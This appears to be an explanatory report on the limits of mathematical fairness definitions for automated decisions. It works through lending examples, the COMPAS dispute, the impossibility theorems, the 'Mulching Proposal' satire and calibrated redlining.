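# Limits of mathematical fairness definitions: the ethics of the task, manipulation of the results, and effects after deployment

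## What fairness definitions measure, and three complaints against them

In the study of automated decisions, a fairness definition is a mathematical condition on how a system treats different groups of people. Such systems are now common. A bank, court or welfare agency enters what it knows about a person into a statistical model, which returns a score. The score is usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as the person repaying a loan or being arrested again within two years. An official or a piece of software then turns the score into a decision. The simplest method is a threshold rule, which selects everyone whose score passes a fixed cut-off.

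An auditor checks such a system by computing a fairness metric, a number that compares groups using the system's decisions and often the outcomes too. A fairness definition requires the groups to be equal, or nearly equal, on that number. These are usually protected groups, whose members share a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts discrimination. The idea is older than machine learning. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. By 2018 the computer science literature contained at least 20 fairness definitions for yes-or-no decisions alone.

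A system's task is what an organisation uses its output to do to people, such as lending to, detaining or investigating them. Its target variable is what the model learns to predict, often a stand-in for what people really care about. For example, a court wants to know about future crime, but its records hold arrests, and a group that the police watch closely will look more criminal in those records than an equally law-abiding group that they leave alone.

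### A lender and two groups

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Of these, 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay a loan. The lender makes the following decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets a loan | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, gets a loan | 10 | 16 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 64 |
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 50% | 20% |
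| Selection rate (share who get a loan) | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate (loans among those who would repay) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (loans among those who would default) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 80% | 50% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and this lender misses it by 18 percentage points. Auditors often express the same comparison as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Group B's impact ratio is 0.64. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender meets both exactly, and 80% of its decisions are correct in each group. Predictive parity requires that the people selected from each group have the positive outcome equally often. The lender misses this badly, since four in five of its borrowers in group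 A repay but only half in group B do.

Calibration applies to scores, not decisions. It requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group, so a score of 7 out of 10 means the same thing for an applicant from A as for one from B.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the two families of definition suit different people. An applicant who would repay wants to know the chance of being wrongly refused, which is an error rate. The lender has only the score when deciding, and wants to know how often people with that score repay. Mitchell and colleagues also note that no real lender could fill in the table, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

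Some researchers prefer to compare individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed what others now call individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. Formally, the decisions about two people may not differ by more than the distance between them, on a measure of similarity specific to the task. The definition therefore depends on the choice of measure. If the measure counts a prestigious school as a mark of merit, it may carry old privileges into the new decisions, a worry that *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) raises. Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), asked instead whether the decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Answering requires a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of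 a person's life, including schooling, income and address. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and what counts as close to the actual one. Most of the argument over fairness metrics concerns the group definitions, partly because an auditor can compute them without settling such questions.

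### Why the definitions conflict

The lender's mixed results follow from arithmetic, not careless design. A group's selection rate always equals its false positive rate plus its base rate times the gap between its true and false positive rates. For group A that is 20% + 50% × 60%, or 50%. For group B it is 20% + 20% × 60%, or 32%. Under equalized odds, only the base rate can differ between the groups, so their selection rates match only if the base rates are equal or the gap between true and false positive rates is zero. If the gap is zero, the lender approves future defaulters at the same rate as future repayers, and its decisions are no better than chance at telling them apart.

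A similar identity ties error rates to predictive parity. Write p for the base rate and PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of selected people for whom the outcome is true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the equation

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8. Both give 20%, as in the table. Now suppose the lender improves its model for group B until 80% of borrowers there repay too, while still approving 80% of those who would. The equation forces the false positive rate in group B down to 5%, against 20% in group A. Chouldechova's result is that a scoring tool that satisfies predictive parity at a given cut-off cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates when base rates differ. (The false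 negative rate is simply 100% minus the true positive rate.)

The equation also allows an exception. If a lender never lent to a defaulter, and approved 40 repayers in group A and 16 in group B, it would have a PPV of 100%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Predictive parity and equalized odds would then both hold despite the unequal base rates. The conflict therefore arises only when a rule makes some false positives, as nearly every real rule does.

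Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores. The first is calibration within groups, in a stricter sense than the one above. For example, exactly 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 must have the outcome. The second is that people without the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same must be true of people with the outcome. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

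To prove this, take a group with base rate p. Let x be the average score of its members for whom the outcome is true and y the average score of the rest. Strict calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If x is below 1, then p/(1 − p) must equal y/(1 − x) in each group, so the base rates are equal. If x is 1, y must be 0, and the scores are perfect.

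Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can approximately meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a computer's.

People often confuse these results. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 textbook by Hendrycks, gives the theorem for demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, with the same two exceptions. But perfect prediction does not reconcile those three. A lender that predicted perfectly would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which violates demographic parity by more than the approval rates in the table do.

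How to respond to the conflict remains open, though none of the writers discussed here disputes the mathematics. Raghavan, who helped prove the theorem, surveys the replies in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* Some philosophers, including Hedden, hold that only calibration bears on fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates mislead, because adding many high-risk people to a group changes its false positive rate even if the cut-off stays the same. Hellman takes the opposite side, arguing that calibration concerns what to believe about people, while fairness concerns how to treat them.

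### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public through a dispute over COMPAS, a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe, now called equivant, sold to American courts and corrections agencies. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. In May 2016, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, charged that the software was biased against Black people.

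The reporters had obtained the scores of everyone whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and had matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Their counts give these rates:

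| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the second and third rows. A Black defendant who did not reoffend was nearly twice as likely as a white one to carry a higher-risk label. Northpointe based its defence on the last row. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejected the finding of racial bias, arguing that its scores were equally accurate for both groups and had predictive parity. It dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency." ProPublica quoted those words in reply and stood by its findings. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False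 Analyses*, the researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company and blamed faulty statistics and data analysis for ProPublica's conclusion. They had tested the scores and found them calibrated.

Both sides' numbers were substantially right. Re-arrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool that came close to predictive parity was bound to have at least one error rate that differed between the groups. If white defendants had the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, Chouldechova's equation would put their false positive rate at about 27%. The rate for Black defendants was 45%, so the difference in base rates alone accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica reported. The choice of cut-off does not explain the disparity either, since Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a stricter threshold.

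The theorem meant that Northpointe had to give something up, but the company could have given up predictive parity. By December 2016 four groups of researchers had independently reached the incompatibility result, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, and Chouldechova had reinterpreted the Broward scores so that errors were equally common for both groups. The share of higher-risk labels that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. Predictive parity got worse, but only because the labels became more accurate for the group that had complained. Broward County said it had not changed how it used the scores.

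Chouldechova's paper also connects error rates to penalties, a point the debate mostly passed over. Suppose a higher-risk label adds a year to someone's penalty. Among people never arrested again, the 21-point gap in false positive rates would then make Black defendants' penalties about two and a half months longer on average. But American federal probation officers use a different risk score to decide whom to help, and there a high-risk label can be a benefit. The same table of errors could describe either system, so we can't tell whether the gap is a harm or an advantage without knowing what the court does with the label.

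### Three complaints

The complaints covered in the rest of this report arise from that gap between the table and the world. They are separate claims, and evidence for one need not support another.

Critics' first complaint is that a system can satisfy a fairness definition while performing a task that nobody should perform. The standard illustration is a satire about correcting the bias in an algorithm that picks old people to be processed into food. Mitchell and colleagues accept the point, using lending as their example. They write that a mathematical definition may show that a lender distributes approvals and refusals fairly, but it cannot show that either action is acceptable, or rule out that cheaper and longer loans would have been better than both. A clear case of a wrong task with faultless metrics would support the complaint, while a definition that reliably failed whenever the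 task was wrong would count against it.

In that form the complaint is hard to dispute, but a defender may reasonably reply that a metric isn't faulty for leaving out something it was never meant to measure. Raghavan's survey offers a version of this defence, in which metrics serve to detect glaring unfairness, not to certify a system as fair. The complaint is stronger if fairness work also makes unethical tasks easier to carry out, by making them seem respectable or by taking up the attention of people who would otherwise object. Showing that this happens requires evidence about how officials, companies and the public behave, which a thought experiment can't supply.

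The complaint about manipulation is that whoever runs or tests a system can get the result they want. One way is fairness hacking, which means choosing the groups, metrics or analyses so that the reported result looks fair or unfair, as desired. From the lending table, a company could truthfully report no gap, while its opponent could truthfully report a gap of 30 points. The other way is to alter the decisions so that the number improves but the treatment of people does not. Hendrycks refers to this when warning that fairness measures are often subject to "proxy gaming", the pursuit of a measured stand-in at the expense of the real goal. Mathematical constructions can show that such manipulation is possible, and experiments can show how large its effect is. Evidence of whether anyone does it will be harder to find, because competent manipulation leaves no sign in the report. The complaint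 would be much weaker if fixing the groups, metric and cut-off in advance, or letting an outsider choose them, left little room to cheat.

The remaining complaint is that the usual metrics don't measure downstream effects, which are changes in people's lives, or in the population, that follow from the decisions. In the table, 16 people in group B receive loans on which they will default. A default can damage a borrower's credit record, so some of those approvals may leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have, even though equalized odds holds. People may also change their behaviour once they learn how a system treats them, and a metric from a single batch of decisions will miss that change. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* concludes that algorithmic fairness is necessary but not sufficient for a just system, and calls for attention to effects over time.

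This complaint would gain support from a model or a record of real decisions in which meeting a definition harmed the group it was supposed to protect, or from two systems with the same metrics and opposite effects. Evidence that meeting a given definition usually improves lives would count against it, as would a workable metric that included later effects. Present metrics leave out consequences, as their formulas show, but critics often go from this to the much stronger claim that no metric could include them.

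Critics raise at least eight other objections to the technical approach. Records seldom contain the truth that a metric assumes; arrest records, for example, are an imperfect measure of crime. Sorting people into groups hides patterns within those groups. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, yet most departments admitted women at the higher rate. Auditors need sensitive data that people have good reason to withhold. No single definition fits every case. Developers look only for the biases they have thought of, and some biases appear only after deployment. A method that works in one setting may fail in another. The algorithm is one part of a larger process, in which officials may overrule it. People can also use the complexity of the subject to hide abuse.

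That list of eight objections explicitly includes manipulation, and the objections about groups and records explain much of how manipulation works. The list partly covers downstream effects, under late-appearing biases and the larger process. It doesn't clearly include the complaint that the task itself is wrong. Most of the eight concern how well a technical method can find or remove discrimination, and a critic could withdraw them all and still think that the system should not exist.

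The three complaints do not follow from the incompatibility theorems, which belong to a separate objection, that there is no single definition of fairness. If everyone agreed on equalized odds, the lender in the table would pass, but half its borrowers in group B would still be heading for default, and the question of whether it should offer these loans at all would remain unasked. The lender could also still choose which groups to compare and what to record as repayment. The complaints would remain even if the definitions did not conflict. If group B had the same 50 repayers as group A and received the same decisions, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity would all hold, but all three complaints would still apply.

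## Can a system be fair at a task that is wrong? The philosophical argument

The best-known case of a terrible task with respectable metrics is a fictional one in *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019). The piece takes the form of a research paper, a case study of cooperation with industry. It describes a company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food. The company starts with paid volunteers, runs short of them, and builds software to find more people. One program searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties. Another uses their photographs to pick out those who seem to be over 60. Drones then collect them. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company brings in researchers to make it ethical.

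The researchers assemble 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, covering 30 groups defined by race and gender, and find that the software disproportionately tags white cisgender men, meaning those who are not transgender. The company's engineers respond by collecting data on 3,000 more people, chiefly women, transgender people and people of colour. These are some of the results:

| Share tagged for mulching | Before the audit | After the audit |
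|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Range across all 30 groups | 0.7% to 44.6% | 41.2% to 56.9% |

The fictional auditors promise to compare false positives and false negatives, but their tables give only selection rates, so they are testing demographic parity. The rates don't quite reach parity, since the lowest is still only 72% of the highest. More importantly, the company becomes fairer by tagging far more people. The rate for white men stays the same while the other 29 rates all rise, and the simple average across the groups goes from 9% to 50%.

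Philosophers call this problem levelling down. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, recall Parfit's objection to egalitarianism, that making the better-off worse off can achieve equality without helping anyone. The problem also arises outside satire. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

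The company also adopts accountability and transparency measures. A drone gives its target ten seconds to dispute the selection, and a human operator hears the appeal. The system lists the variables behind the decision, including the number of birthday cards the person received from relatives. Afterwards the family has 30 days to complain, and if it wins, the company offers it another old person at a discount. Defenders of fairness metrics often say that metrics also need procedural safeguards, and the satire includes such safeguards.

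Keyes and colleagues then have imagined critics raise the obvious objection, that the audit treats the morality of the system as something engineers can fix with better data and ignores whether murdering the elderly is wrong in principle. They say "the problem is not how the sausage gets made." Few readers will disagree, but agreement about one absurd case doesn't show what the metrics lack or whether a better metric could supply it.

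### The renaming argument

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed equalized odds, calls a property of a predictor "oblivious" if the property depends only on the joint distribution of group, true outcome and prediction. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, that distribution consists of eight probabilities. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all oblivious, as is calibration, which uses a score in place of the decision.

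If the lender's eight counts described a charity that awards scholarships, with graduation as its target variable, the true positive rate would still be 80% in both groups, and group B's impact ratio would still be 0.64. Every value would also stay the same if "given a scholarship" were replaced with "killed" and "would graduate" with "old and friendless".

An acceptable system and an unacceptable one can have the same eight numbers, so no condition on those numbers can hold for every acceptable system and fail for every unacceptable one. This applies to any combination of existing group metrics and to any new metric computed from the same numbers. The argument assumes only that a good task and a bad one could produce the same numbers, which is hard to deny.

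A sensible auditor wouldn't apply these metrics blindly, but would have to rely on knowledge from outside the formula. Equal opportunity concerns people with what Hardt and colleagues call the "advantaged" outcome, so somebody must know which outcome that is. An auditor who learned that the decision is a killing would care more about false positives. But equalized odds already compares both false positives and false negatives, so shifting the focus from one to the other won't expose the company.

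Talking about a system's errors also requires an assumption about its task. In the renamed system, a true positive is a victim who met the company's criterion, so anyone who reports a true positive rate has granted that some killings are correct. Weerts and colleagues argue that the fairness of a distribution depends partly on how a decision affects people and on their moral claim to a benefit or against a burden. In their lending example, a loan helps an applicant who will repay and harms one who will default. A scholarship applicant who would graduate may have a better claim than one who would not, but the number of friends a person has does not affect their claim to stay alive.

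A better objection is that the satire's auditors never compare age groups, even though age is a protected trait in many settings. If they had, the system would have failed demographic parity, because it targets only people who look over 60. But the company could comply by taking young people at the same rate. Since equality can always be achieved without stopping the system, failing the metric doesn't support an objection to the task itself.

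In fact the simplest way to meet most definitions is to treat everyone identically. Hardt and colleagues point out that a predictor that always gives the same answer satisfies equalized odds. A company that killed everybody would therefore pass, and would have demographic parity as well. (It would fail predictive parity if base rates differed, since the share of victims who met its criterion would differ too.)

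The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between cases where what a person is due depends on how others fare, as when two equally good students apply for one scholarship, and cases where it doesn't. Group metrics address complaints that depend on comparison. A victim of the mulching company would have just as strong a complaint if the company killed everyone else too. Some scholars would call this a complaint about justice and keep the word "fairness" for comparisons, but the complaint is equally strong under either name.

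### Definitions that use more information

Individual, counterfactual and welfare-based definitions use more than eight numbers, so the renaming argument doesn't dispose of them.

Dwork and colleagues turn individual fairness into an optimisation problem, in which an organisation minimises its expected loss while treating similar people similarly. The organisation may choose any loss function, because Dwork and colleagues wanted to leave companies "as much freedom as possible". A mulching company could base its loss function on each person's food value, and would then have to give equally old and lonely people nearly the same chance of being eaten.

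Outsiders can influence the system through the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues want this measure to be public, and they expect a regulator or civil rights organisation to set it in most cases. Suppose a regulator rules that all people are identical where killing is concerned, so the distance between any two is zero. The company must then give everyone the same chance of dying, and a lottery with equal odds would comply. No choice of distances can force that chance down to zero, because the condition limits only how differently people are treated.

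Under the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness*, an isolated old Black woman counts as fairly treated if the company would also have taken her had she been white. The causal model can include much about how race affects a life, but the definition requires only that the decision stay the same. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) also objects that causal accounts treat race as a variable that can be turned on or off.

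A definition based on welfare comes closest to escaping this problem. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) observes that nearly all existing definitions equalise some benefit, and it also considers welfare and risk. The title refers to the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose social arrangements without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone choosing this way, with roughly an even chance of being tagged by the audited system, would reject it however evenly the risk was spread. Under this definition, renaming the outcome matters because death and a scholarship have very different effects on welfare.

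Even so, anyone using the welfare approach must put a value on each outcome, decide whose welfare counts, and include the option of having no system at all. If every option is a version of mulching, the method will select the best version. If the calculation adds up the welfare of everyone affected, including those who eat the food, the benefit to enough diners could outweigh a few deaths. A person who believes in a right not to be killed would reject the system without doing the calculation. The welfare approach can therefore show that a task is bad, but only after someone has made most of the moral judgement and entered it as data.

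Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, also argues that researchers should study welfare, because most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. For example, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to compare lending rules by how much profit each would preserve. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, and demographic parity kept 69.8%. They also calculated how many people who would not default would qualify for loans, but not how the loans would affect them.

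### Face analysis and the objection to surveillance

Real disputes are less one-sided than the satire. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Vendors including Microsoft and IBM later released versions with smaller gaps, which was a success by the study's measure.

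Smaller racial gaps in error rates did not satisfy people who objected to face analysis itself. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the 2023 textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues that narrowing these gaps is not a useful response to concerns about oppressive uses of the technology. It cites William Jamal Richardson's 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. This criticism comes from inside the field, since Hardt also co-wrote the papers that introduced individual fairness and equalized odds.

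Equal accuracy across groups answers some objections to a system but not others. Suppose police cameras scan 10,000 people from each of two groups, none of them on a watch list, and wrongly match 10 people in one group and 100 in the other. An improved model reduces the 100 to 10, sparing 90 people a wrongful stop and perhaps an arrest. This addresses the fear of being mistaken for a suspect. But the police still scan all 20,000 people, so it does not address the fear that they will learn who attended a demonstration. People with that fear may be worse off if the old software often failed to recognise members of their group.

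The critics object to particular tasks, so their conclusion doesn't apply to every use of the same software. For a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner, equal accuracy would resolve most of a user's reasonable complaints. *Gender Shades* also doesn't lose value just because a police force might welcome a better product.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS scores if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people before trial because of their risk means jailing them for crimes they have not committed, and philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether a state may do that. Narayanan takes no side in that debate, but insists that it is separate from the one about race.

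Evidence can bear on it, too. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people who meet that standard. Narayanan acknowledges that other survey methods might give a different answer. But if their conclusion is right, detention based on these scores is unjustified for defendants of every race, and they reached that result without comparing groups.

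### Abstraction, ideals and structural injustice

Several critics blame the limits of fairness definitions on the way researchers set up the problem. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, argue that statistical fairness gives no way to assess whether a tool's purpose is just and does not capture failings that all groups share. In Broward County, for example, roughly two in five of the higher-risk labels in each racial group went to people who were not arrested again, which defendants of either race could complain about.

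Green and Hu's most interesting example is sentencing, which has several aims: preventing further crimes by the offender, deterring other people, rehabilitating the offender and imposing just punishment. Only the first has produced data that suit machine learning. A court that adopts a risk score may therefore give that aim more weight, which would shift sentencing policy without public debate. The choice of target variable can thus change the task itself, and an auditor who takes the task as fixed will miss the change. Green and Hu warn of this danger but don't measure how judges' reasoning changes.

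Selbst and co-authors named such mistakes in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Researchers fall into the "framing trap" when they model an algorithm but leave out the institution around it, and into the "solutionism trap" when they fail to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. Narayanan thinks the narrow framing attracts computer scientists because it gives them a clean problem they can solve.

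Hiring software shows what the framing can leave out. Journalists found that Retorio, a tool that analyses video interviews, gave much higher scores to the same video after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Narayanan suspects that many such products are "elaborate random number generators." A random number generator would do very well in a bias audit, because on average it selects every group at the same rate and makes errors equally often in each. It would still waste applicants' time, demean them, and give the employer no information about them.

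Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), borrow a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, while non-ideal theory asks what people should do in an unjust one. They argue that fairness definitions resemble a small piece of ideal theory. Engineers start from a just world in which the groups would be equal on some measure, treat the gap as the injustice, and try to close it. But the same gap can have different causes. Two lenders could each approve 50% of group A and 32% of group B, one because its staff mark down applications from group B, and the other because applicants from group B earn less after local employers refused to hire their parents. Different people are responsible in each case, and different remedies would help.

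Accounts of structural injustice start from the second kind of case. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook, describes how race and gender can organise a whole society, limiting people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once. Green and Hu apply this to risk scores, attributing the higher re-arrest rate among Black Americans to a long history of discrimination that includes segregation, police brutality and underfunded services. On this view, using even an accurate, calibrated score extends the injustice, because it punishes people for having lived under those conditions.

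*Evidence Without Injustice* tries to isolate this kind of wrong by comparing two policing tools, one based on historical crime data and the other on video footage. If either tool sends more police to minority neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods will suffer more false identifications and unwarranted stops. Unequal error rates therefore can't explain why the tools strike people as morally different. The paper accepts that critics can accuse the crime-data tool of what the legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls compounding injustice, but finds that account inadequate too and proposes its own counterfactual test. The argument depends on an intuition about the two tools, and a reader who doesn't share it has little reason to accept the conclusion.

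In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) proposes replacing "formal" algorithmic fairness, which examines one decision procedure in isolation, with a method called "substantive algorithmic fairness". Structural critics don't necessarily object to the task itself. Lending, for example, is usually worth doing, and these critics may want banks to do more of it in poor neighbourhoods. The mulching objection and the structural one both concern things that group metrics omit, but the first leads to a demand to stop and the second to a demand for repair.

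Some structural wrongs could be measured. Narayanan notes that employers mostly use automated screening for low-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely for the software engineers who build it. Existing definitions don't capture this difference because they compare people within one system, but an auditor could compare who faces automated screening with who gets a human interviewer.

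### Fairness as one requirement among several

Defenders of fairness metrics reply that nobody offered them as sufficient, and the record mostly supports this. Hardt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that satisfying their definition does not conclusively prove fairness, and that violating it does not prove unfairness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan regard all such metrics as diagnostics at best.

Dwork and colleagues were less careful, writing that their "absolute guarantee of fairness frees the vendor from regulatory concerns." *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of 45 software engineering papers, found that about half of the studies used formal and statistical metrics, and that researchers described fairness as a software attribute that engineers can test and verify. These findings indicate where research effort goes, but they don't establish that engineers believe a passing result makes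 a product acceptable.

If fairness is only one requirement, something else has to rule out bad tasks. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) proposes a Reasonable Endorsement Test, under which an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to the action could reasonably endorse. Mulching fails this test without any comparison between groups. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, a conceptual paper that does not test its proposal, suggests first excluding uses that violate minimum rights, then comparing the remaining options on several criteria. Some laws already take this approach by banning certain uses outright.

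*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) adds that the question of whether a system should have power over people (legitimacy) comes before the question of how it should use that power (fairness). The textbook goes further, calling debates about distribution within a fundamentally unjust institution "at best a waste of time".

Fairness still seems to matter when the task itself is wrong. Two police forces might each detain 100 innocent people, one taking all of them from a single minority and the other taking them at random from the whole city. Both forces do wrong, but the first also singles out a group for abuse, which gives its members a further complaint. Disputes about an institution's legitimacy can also last for decades, and the people a court detains in the meantime have an interest in equal treatment. A large disparity may even lead the public to doubt the institution.

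But this defence assumes that the number of victims stays constant, which group metrics don't require. The original mulching system tagged an average of 9% of each group, with large differences between groups. The audited system tagged an average of 50%, with little difference between groups. Equality has some value even in a bad task, but hardly anyone would think it justifies tagging so many more people.

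Another reply is to widen the meaning of fairness. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness as a contextual and multi-valent concept* divides it into six parts, only one of which concerns metrics. Another part, "application fairness", covers decisions about where, when and how to use a system, and requires its goals to be acceptable to the people it affects. The institute's example is live face recognition at public events, which may especially worry communities that the police have long watched closely. It advises consulting these communities when planning the project, before anyone asks whether an accurate system is feasible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise notes that people use "algorithmic bias" as shorthand for problems that begin as early as the original idea for a system.

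A system cannot be fair at a wrong task in this wide sense, but it can in the narrow sense. Either usage is defensible, and the choice between them doesn't change how acceptable a system is. The wide sense matches the way many people talk, but no formula can compute it. Someone has to ask the people affected, and they may object, as welfare recipients in Amsterdam did to a fraud-prediction model that the city had tried to make unbiased. A company can mislead people if it tests for fairness in the narrow sense and advertises it in the wide one.

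### Whether a metric makes a bad task respectable

The critics' more serious charge is that fairness work helps bad systems survive. In Keyes and colleagues' paper, imagined critics accuse the auditors of giving the company a "stamp of scientific approval". *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* argues that discussing fairness without first establishing legitimacy tacitly endorses the decision-maker's power. According to the textbook, advocates often attack a system for bias because that argument is easier to win than one about legitimacy. Companies then find it fairly easy to equalise their decisions without answering the original objection about legitimacy.

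The best evidence again comes from hiring software. According to Narayanan, vendors gained considerable publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products worked at all. This shows that companies see value in the audits, but not whether the publicity persuaded any employer to buy a product or any critic to drop an objection.

Concerns about fairness have, however, led organisations to drop or change some systems. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding that it was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks the fairness movement has prevented little harm overall but credits it with sustained pressure on companies and governments. Narayanan says only that many scholars assert or imply that the movement also delays deeper reform, and that this is hard to test.

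A survey could test part of the charge that passing a bias audit gives a system undeserved respectability. Researchers would describe a police face recognition system to all participants, tell a random half that it had passed an independent bias audit, and ask everyone whether the police should use it. Higher support in that half wouldn't prove the charge, because people who worry about mistaken arrests have good reason to be reassured. The researchers would also need to ask beforehand what each person objected to. If support also rose among those who objected to being watched, the audit would have given the system undeserved respectability, since a bias audit doesn't address that objection.

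Effects on institutions would be harder to establish. A study could follow city councils that were considering bans on face recognition when their vendors announced more equal error rates, and see whether they dropped the proposed bans more often than similar councils whose vendors had made no such announcement.

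## Mathematical proofs that unfair treatment can satisfy a fairness definition

Passing a bias audit means less if an organisation can discriminate and still pass. Suppose the task is acceptable, such as ordinary lending, and everyone has agreed on a fairness definition. For each of the popular group definitions, researchers have described a system that satisfies it while treating people unfairly. One such example proves that the definition does not guarantee fair treatment. The examples also show how a dishonest organisation might get a discriminatory system through an audit, and some prompted researchers to propose stronger definitions.

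### Redlining with a calibrated score

Redlining means refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or belong to a minority. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a bank can do this with a calibrated score by basing the score on applicants' postal districts and ignoring everything else it knows about them.

Suppose everyone in District 1 has a 10% risk of default. In District 2, 60% of the applicants in each racial group have a 10% risk and the other 40% have a 60% risk. The bank lends to anyone with a score below 20%.

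| | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| District 1, 10% risk | 80 | 20 |
| District 2, 10% risk | 12 | 48 |
| District 2, 60% risk | 8 | 32 |
| Loans if the bank scores individuals | 92 | 68 |
| Loans if the bank scores districts | 80 | 20 |

The average risk in District 2 is 60% × 10% + 40% × 60%, or 30%, so the bank gives everyone there a score of 30% and refuses them all. This score is perfectly calibrated, because in each group, 30% of the people who receive it would default. Predictive parity holds too, because 90% of borrowers in each group repay. But the bank turns away 60 people whom it would have accepted on their individual records, 48 of them from the minority.

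The bank also loses money, because those 60 people are as safe as the customers it accepts. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, meaning that a business acts as if it would pay to avoid certain people. Following the economist Gary Becker, Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the term to ignorance as well as prejudice. An inexperienced developer who left income out of the model could produce the same decisions as a bigot, and no one could tell from the scores which of them had built the model.

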